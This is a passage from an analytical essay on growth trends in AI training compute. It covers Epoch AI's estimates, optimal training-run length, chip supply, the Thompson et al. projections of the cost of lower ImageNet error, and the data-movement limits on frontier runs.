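How much growth slowed depends on whether the AlphaGo systems are included. In 2024, Epoch AI studied models that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out. It excluded AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master because, unlike most modern training runs, they spent most of their compute on simulated games. It found that growth without them slowed around 2018 to 4.2-fold a year, a doubling every 5.8 months. With them included, the later rate is 3.3-fold a year.

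The slowdown may have happened because early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more existing GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build. Epoch AI suggests this explanation without much confidence. Sevilla and colleagues also mention the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the possibility that companies kept some large models secret.

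The long-term rate has changed little since. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, put growth at about 4.3-fold a year from 2010 to December 2026. The database has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, so the recent part of the trend is the least certain. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. Some of the growth therefore comes from replacing 32-bit arithmetic with faster, less precise operations.

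### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimated how quickly the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run have each grown in the largest training runs since 2018. The ranges below span the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the last two columns follow from the central estimates.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth | Effect over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
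| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% | 14-fold |
| Length of run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% | 8-fold |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% | 6-fold |

Longer runs have therefore added to the growth in compute. More and faster chips would have raised compute 2.4-fold a year (1.69 × 1.41) even if runs had stayed the same length. The same chips would have cut training time by that factor every year if developers had kept compute constant, much as happened with ResNet-50.

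The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one factor or another. Utilisation may have contributed a little, as it rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with figures. The estimate for chip speed rises to 1.6-fold if the data begin in 2017.

Training runs now use many more chips than they once did. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs used in Google's architecture search with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

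In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019 and found that their performance doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Since training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the same period, longer runs had to make up much of the difference.

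Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and put the cost of Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and less of it to better hardware. Developers kept paying because larger runs kept producing better models. When competitors are training better models, a company gains much more from doing the same than from finishing its existing model in a tenth of the time.

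### How long should a run last?

The largest language model training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5, according to a 2025 Epoch AI analysis of 38 models. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a run that starts later can overtake one already under way, which is an economic reason to expect runs to stop getting longer.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best length for a developer who has a fixed budget, buys chips at the start and wants the most useful compute by a deadline. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses technology that is e^(−gL) times as effective as what will be available at the deadline, and it has L years to use it:

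useful compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL)

Starting earlier increases the first term and reduces the second. The slope of this expression is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when:

L = 1/g

Epoch AI assumes that computation per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold a year. This gives:

g = ln(1.35) + ln(3) = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

L = 1 / 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

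If a developer starts an 18-month training run today, a competitor with the same budget can wait 9.4 months, by which time chips and methods are three times as effective per dollar, and then train for 8.6 months. Both runs finish on the same day, but the competitor's has done 43% more useful computation.

The formula also shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length:

| Length of run | Useful compute, as a share of the best possible |
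|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Training runs of six months to a year give nearly the same result, so the argument is much stronger against two-year runs than against one-year runs. The inputs are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects actual runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

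The estimated best length for a training run depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. The 2022 version of the estimate used Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving in compute on ImageNet over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, and gave 1.2 years. With no algorithmic progress, it gave 3.6 years.

Growing budgets give developers another reason to wait, because a later run can have a larger budget. Including budget growth in the 2022 calculation shortened the optimal run length to 6.5 months. But a developer who can add new chips during a run can start before the extra money arrives. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and got an optimal length of 10.2 months. They assumed that the training method stays fixed once a run has begun, so better algorithms are still a reason to start later.

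One objection is that developers rarely have a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many laboratories start runs at different times, and the one whose run is closest to the best length will tend to release the model trained with the most compute in any given quarter. This argument is reasonable if the laboratories have similar budgets, but a company with far more chips than its rivals could train for too long and still lead.

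The calculation also assumes that developers buy their chips. A developer who rents chips pays by the hour, and does best to wait until just before the deadline and then use many chips for a short time. This works for a run that needs a small part of a cloud company's capacity, but the largest runs need too many chips. Limits on batch size also restrict how many chips a single run can use efficiently.

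Practical problems favour shorter runs. Hardware fails, and an error found late can waste months of work. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook for Meta's language model OPT, whose team could train on 128 servers for at most a day or two at a time before a failure needed attention.

### The supply of chips

The growth of the largest runs also depends on how many chips manufacturers can make. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies bought NVIDIA's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before a new generation of chips.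 The data did not yet include sales of NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

These figures are for new chips. The total in use has grown at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is higher because it includes the surge of 2023.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year and runs get 1.4 times as long each year, the compute for a run that uses a constant share of the world's chips grows 3.5-fold a year. For their compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs must use a rising share of the chips or use them more efficiently. Computing power has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

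The share can still rise, since no single developer has most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, when companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million worldwide. OpenAI also needs many of its chips to run finished models for its users.

In June 2025, the largest data centre had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, it would take four months to perform the 9.4 × 10^26 operations estimated for GPT-6 Astra. At the same speed, it could perform the operations in a 90-epoch ResNet-50 run in 0.03 seconds, but ResNet-50 could not use that many chips. Even a batch of 65,536 images would leave more than three-quarters of the chips with no image to process.

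## How well do these trends forecast the computation AI will need?

Forecasts based on image networks have changed greatly when researchers added a few years of data or counted a different quantity. One estimate of the compute needed for 5% error on ImageNet fell a hundredfold in two years. A forecast of when neural networks would match the human brain in size now looks either about right or nearly 30 years too late, depending on how one counts units.

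### Units and the human brain

In a 2016 textbook, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville estimated that the number of units in neural networks had doubled about every 2.4 years since the introduction of hidden layers. At that rate, networks would not have as many units as the brain has neurons until at least the 2050s. They added that new technology might allow faster growth.

Starting from AlexNet's 659,272 units gives a similar date. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, 130,000 times as many, which is 17 doublings:

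17 × 2.4 years = 41 years after 2012, or 2053

Individual networks can be far from this trend. VGG-16 has 13.6 million units, 21 times as many as AlexNet when counted the same way, mostly because its early feature maps are so large. The trend gives only a 1.8-fold increase over the two years between them.

Language models are harder to compare with the trend because their units can be counted in two ways. GPT-3's published layer sizes give about 10.6 million units for each token it processes. The trend from AlexNet reaches that number in late 2021, about a year after GPT-3 appeared. But AlexNet's count includes every position in the image. A similar count for GPT-3 would include all 2,048 tokens it can process at once, giving 22 billion units, which the trend doesn't reach until 2048.

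Neither the number of units nor the number of weights is a good guide to the computation a network needs. Goodfellow and his co-authors noted that a biological neuron may do something more complicated than an artificial unit. The number of weights also grew much faster than the number of units did in their trend. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* finds that growth in the number of weights in language models sped up between 2016 and 2018, to a doubling every four to eight months. In the largest convolutional networks, the number of weights doubled about every 16 months between AlexNet and the largest SEER.

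### The projected cost of lower error

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, compared the error of 51 ImageNet networks with the arithmetic each needs for one pass. They defined performance as one divided by the error, and found that computation rose with about the ninth power of performance (95% interval for the exponent: 7 to 13.9). Halving the error would therefore take about 2^9 = 512 times as much computation. The fit explained 43% of the variation between networks, so many were far from the fitted line.

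Theory suggests that halving the error could take as little as 16 times the computation. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many. If the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the examples, each example also takes four times as much computation. Thompson and colleagues saw the gap between 16 and 512 as a sign that researchers might still find much more efficient methods.

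In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) projected the training compute needed for lower errors. The best network at the time had a top-1 error of 11.5%. They estimated that reaching 5% would take about 10^28 FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit about 10 billion pounds of carbon dioxide, which they compared to a month of New York City's emissions.

The ninth-power rule does not give these figures. Going from 11.5% to 5% improves performance 2.3-fold, so the increase in compute would be:

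ninth power: 2.3^9 = 1,800-fold

fourteenth power: 2.3^14 = 116,000-fold

Thompson and colleagues give a 100,000-fold increase. They appear to have used a separate fit, with a power of about 14, to the 13 networks whose training hardware and time they could estimate. That fit is very uncertain. Moving its slope by one standard error either way changes the increase to about 10,000-fold or 17 million-fold.

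A 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* used data on 80 networks and counted all the operations in training. Compute now rose with about the twelfth power of performance, so halving the error would take over 5,000 times as much compute. The fit explained 71% of the variation. The projection for 5% error still fell, to 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion, because it started from a lower error and the hardware data now gave a power of 10.8.

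The best network in the revision was CoCa, a Google transformer trained on images and captions, with an error of 9.0%. The fitted formula gives estimates of about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million for reaching that error, which may differ from what Google actually used and spent. The 2020 version gave the same round figures for an error of 11.5%, so the error fell by about a fifth without a clear rise in the estimated cost. Progress was still slightly slower than *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* had suggested. It extended the recent trend to 5% error by 2025, which implies an error of about 8.2% in mid-2022.

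### Objections to the projection

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, and the data can't settle which curve is right. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a formula they considered plausible, in which compute rises exponentially as error falls. It gives 10^30 FLOP for 5% error, 10,000 times the main estimate. For 1% error, the main formula gives 10^33 FLOP and the exponential one gives 10^92. Forecasting the compute needed for 1% error may also be of little use, because many ImageNet photographs show several kinds of object and only one label counts as correct.

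The costs assume the hardware available when the team made the projection. Methods improve too. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their formula, three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance halves about every 11 months, which falls between other researchers' estimates of 9 and 16 months.

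Studies that enlarge a single family of networks sometimes find much faster gains. For NASNet, a Google family designed by automated search, computation rises with only the 5.3rd power of performance. Thompson and colleagues think such results are misleading, because poor small networks can make a family's performance improve quickly with size. They extended NASNet's curve to the size of one of the largest vision networks and got an error of 6.85%, over two percentage points better than any real network. They took this as a sign that the curve would not continue that far. Their argument is reasonable, but the large NASNet is hypothetical, so the calculation does not test it. EfficientNet is better evidence for their view, because its networks are close to the best at most sizes and its power of 12.3 almost matches the field's.

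Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to meet their targets because they thought the cost would be prohibitive. Developers have since used more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, but for language models. Companies could afford this much computation because language models were a more valuable use for it than classifying photographs. GPT-6 Astra's training used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, several times what the revised formula gives for 5% error on ImageNet.

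*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* defends the extrapolation as a way to show the size of the problem rather than a precise prediction. The extrapolation was sound as a warning that researchers could not keep reducing ImageNet error just by adding compute, but it was much less useful as a forecast of how much compute the AI industry would use.

### Matching today's accuracy in five years

Suppose that a system takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, and that someone wants to train one with the same accuracy in five years. The two main ImageNet estimates of algorithmic progress give:

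halving every 16 months: 2^(60/16) = 13 times less compute

halving every 9 months: 2^(60/9) = 102 times less compute

We convert compute into chips by assuming H100s that run for 30 days at 40% of their peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s. The cost depends on who owns the chips. *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI* gives a simple way to estimate an owner's cost by adding depreciation and electricity. In its example, a language model is trained for 21 days on 2,048 A100s, each of which costs $15,000 and loses a quarter of its value per year. Depreciation comes to about $450,000 and electricity to $67,000, or roughly 50 cents per chip-hour in total. By the same method, an H100 bought at its release price of $34,000 costs about $1.10 an hour.

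| | Compute (FLOP) | H100s for 30 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^24 | 974 | $770,000 |
| In five years, halving every 16 months | 7.4 × 10^22 | 72 | $57,000 |
| In five years, halving every 9 months | 9.8 × 10^21 | 10 | $7,600 |

The 7.6-fold difference in compute means the same difference in the number of chips and in cost. Better chips would lower both future costs by the same proportion. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the two costs fall to about $14,000 and $1,900. These figures exclude networking, buildings and staff, so actual spending would be higher.

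The uncertainty is much wider than the table shows. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval of 4 to 25 months implies a reduction of between 5-fold and 33,000-fold over five years. Their formula may also fail outside the range of their data. A careful forecaster would give a range and prefer a short horizon, since the two central estimates differ only 1.5-fold after one year.

### Why the largest runs need more compute

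A forecast for the best system that developers can build goes in the opposite direction. The compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.3-fold a year. Another five years of this would be:

4.3^5 = 1,470-fold, or from 9.4 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP

Better methods do not reduce this figure, because developers use the compute they save to train better systems. If methods improved as quickly as they did on ImageNet, then to match the largest run five years from now, today's methods would need 20,000 to 150,000 times the compute of today's largest run.

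The cost of computation may prevent this growth. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, it rises 7.3-fold in five years, so spending on the largest run would have to rise about 200-fold. If performance per dollar instead doubles every 2.5 years, spending would have to rise about 330-fold if computation grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for the largest models, or 370-fold if it grows 4.3-fold a year.

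### What more chips can do

Finishing a run sooner by adding chips also has limits. Amdahl's law gives the speedup when only part of a job can be divided:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Here N is the number of chips and s is the share of the original time taken by work that cannot be divided. If s is 5%, 16 chips give a speedup of 9.1 and 1,024 chips give 19.6, and the speedup cannot exceed 20 however many chips are used.

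Facebook's ResNet-50 runs provide a test of Amdahl's law. Training was 29 times as fast on 256 GPUs as on 8, with 32 times as many chips. If the whole shortfall came from work that could not be divided among GPUs, that work took up 0.33% of the eight-GPU training time. Adding more GPUs could then make training at most about 300 times as fast as on eight, cutting it from 29 hours to just under six minutes. For 1,024 GPUs, the law predicts 19 minutes.

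Akiba and colleagues took 15 minutes on 1,024 of the same chips. Their batches were four times as large as Facebook's, so they needed a quarter as many updates and exchanged gradients less often. Amdahl's law is useful for forecasting when the training method stays the same, but engineers can often change the method to reduce the part of the work that cannot be divided among chips.

### Limits from moving data

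Some of that work is very hard to remove. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled how large a three-month training run could get on chips like the H100. In their model, utilisation starts to fall above about 10^28 FLOP, and runs above about 10^31 FLOP are impossible with any number of chips.

The lower limit comes from the amount of data that chips have to move. Multiplying two M by M matrices takes M³ multiply-adds but requires reading or writing only 3M² numbers, which is M/3 multiply-adds per number. An H100 can do about 299 multiply-adds with 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one number to or from memory, so M must be about 900 for the arithmetic to take as long as moving the data. Spreading a layer over more chips leaves each chip with a smaller block of the matrices to multiply.

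Links between servers are slower still. For servers with eight H100s and ordinary links, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each server needs blocks of weights about 26,000 wide. Faster chips would need even larger blocks, so they would not help without faster links. With the fastest links already on sale, the limit rises to about 10^30 FLOP.

The upper limit comes from delays. Each layer has to wait for the one before it, and each update has to wait for the previous update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and allowed 9 microseconds to include communication. For a network with 100 blocks of two multiplications each:

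one update, forward and backward: 100 × 2 × 2 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

updates in three months: 7.9 million seconds / 3.6 milliseconds = 2.2 billion

tokens, at 4 million per update: 8.8 × 10^15

weights, at 20 tokens per weight: 4.4 × 10^14

training compute: 6 × weights × tokens = 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP

The factor of 6 is the same as in the compute formula for AlexNet, but here training uses each weight once per token. A run twice as long could use four times as much compute, because it could process twice as many tokens and so could train twice as many weights.

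The same reasoning gives a rough minimum training time for ResNet-50. With 50 layers, two passes and 9 microseconds per step, each update takes at least 0.9 milliseconds. Fujitsu's 1,440 updates would then take at least 1.3 seconds, compared with the 24-second record. The limit on batch size also affects this minimum, since it sets the number of updates.

### How firm are the limits?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest training runs to reach 10^28 FLOP in about three years, around late 2027. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the largest runs would reach that size in spring 2028. The forecast is roughly on course, but no run is yet large enough to test whether utilisation falls.

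The limits depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute, or a power of 0.17. They cite a higher estimate of 0.33 from Bi and colleagues. More optimistic assumptions like this one could raise the lower limit about a thousandfold. Wider networks with fewer layers would also raise the limits, but there is little research on how far developers can take this without losing performance.

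Later measurements suggest higher limits. Merrill and colleagues found in 2025 that the critical batch size of two language models levelled off at about 17 million tokens, compared with the 4 million assumed here. Using 17 million would raise the limits 18-fold. But their models had at most 7 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the result holds for the largest models. Another estimate is that the critical batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power of 0.47. If weights and tokens grow in proportion, this implies a power of about 0.24 for compute, which is between the two earlier figures.

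Changes in hardware could also move the limits. Cutting delays tenfold would raise the upper limit a hundredfold, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that links similar to today's could improve on that. Their model also leaves out some operations that take time, including part of the data movement in attention layers, so utilisation could start to fall earlier than they predict.

### What image networks can tell us about language models

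Researchers disagree about how widely the ImageNet results apply. Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the lessons from image classification "apply broadly", but the numbers in their 2022 revision vary by task. The hardware needed rises with about the 11th power of performance for ImageNet and for question answering, the 16th for object detection, and the 37th for recognising names in text. The fits for tasks other than ImageNet each use 20 systems or fewer. The 2020 version gave a power of about 50 for object detection.

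Thompson and colleagues also left out systems that generate text, because their tests needed answers that were clearly right or wrong. Their results therefore do not cover the kind of system that now uses the most training compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu point to results outside machine learning that broadly support the finding that better methods matter about as much as more computing power. In one study of optimisation programs, hardware became about 20 times faster over two decades, while better algorithms gave a speedup of 9-fold on one class of problem and 50-fold on another. For chess programs, hardware contributed about twice as much as software. These comparisons make it likely that both hardware and algorithms will matter for language models, but they do not give a rate of progress to use in a forecast.

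Developers can train a larger image classifier on the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, usually for many epochs, but they usually add text when they add weights to a language model. The 65-billion-weight language model in the 2,048-chip example trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 22 per weight. If the number of tokens per weight stays fixed, a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many tokens and 100 times as much compute. The network at Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's upper limit would need over 6,000 times as many tokens as the 65-billion-weight model, so developers could run short of text before they reached that limit.

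Language models also differ from convolutional networks in how often they use each weight. Most of a transformer's arithmetic is in fully connected layers, which use each weight once per token, so the number of weights and tokens is enough to estimate training compute. In convolutional networks, the number of times each weight is used per image varies widely, so the number of weights is a poor guide to compute. However, some language models divide their layers into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token, so their total number of weights overstates the arithmetic.

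A third difference is how much computation a system uses to answer a question. Some language models can give better answers by working for longer. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* points out that in a chart OpenAI published, performance rose steadily only because each step multiplied the computation by a constant factor. OpenAI did not give the amounts of computation, so the chart is little help in forecasting how much will be needed.

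Image classifiers also used extra computation at test time, on a small scale, when testers averaged predictions over several crops of each image. For GoogLeNet, each roughly tenfold increase in this computation cut the top-5 error by about one percentage point. GoogLeNet was still a good classifier without the extra crops, but language models now rely heavily on computation while answering to solve hard problems. A forecast based only on training would miss this computation.

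### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| How much memory will a network's weights take up? | Number of weights and bytes per weight |
| How long will a known network take to train on a new system? | Training compute and useful speed at that number of chips |
| How cheaply can someone match today's accuracy later? | Compute needed for that accuracy, with a range of halving times |
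| How much compute will the largest run use? | Growth in the largest runs, checked against budgets, chip supply and data movement |
| How many chips will AI need in total? | Compute for training, experiments and answering users |

Training records such as ResNet-50's 24 seconds suit only the second question, and only for similar networks.

Total demand for computation depends heavily on how many people use a system. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* notes that running a widely used model can cost more than training it. A forecaster who counts only training compute could therefore predict the size of the largest training run correctly and still badly underestimate how many chips the industry needs.

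*A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* estimates the cost of reaching a chosen accuracy. It combines scaling laws with transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network already trained on other images. For someone planning a single vision system, this estimate is usually a better starting point than the compute used in record runs, because most of the training has already been paid for.
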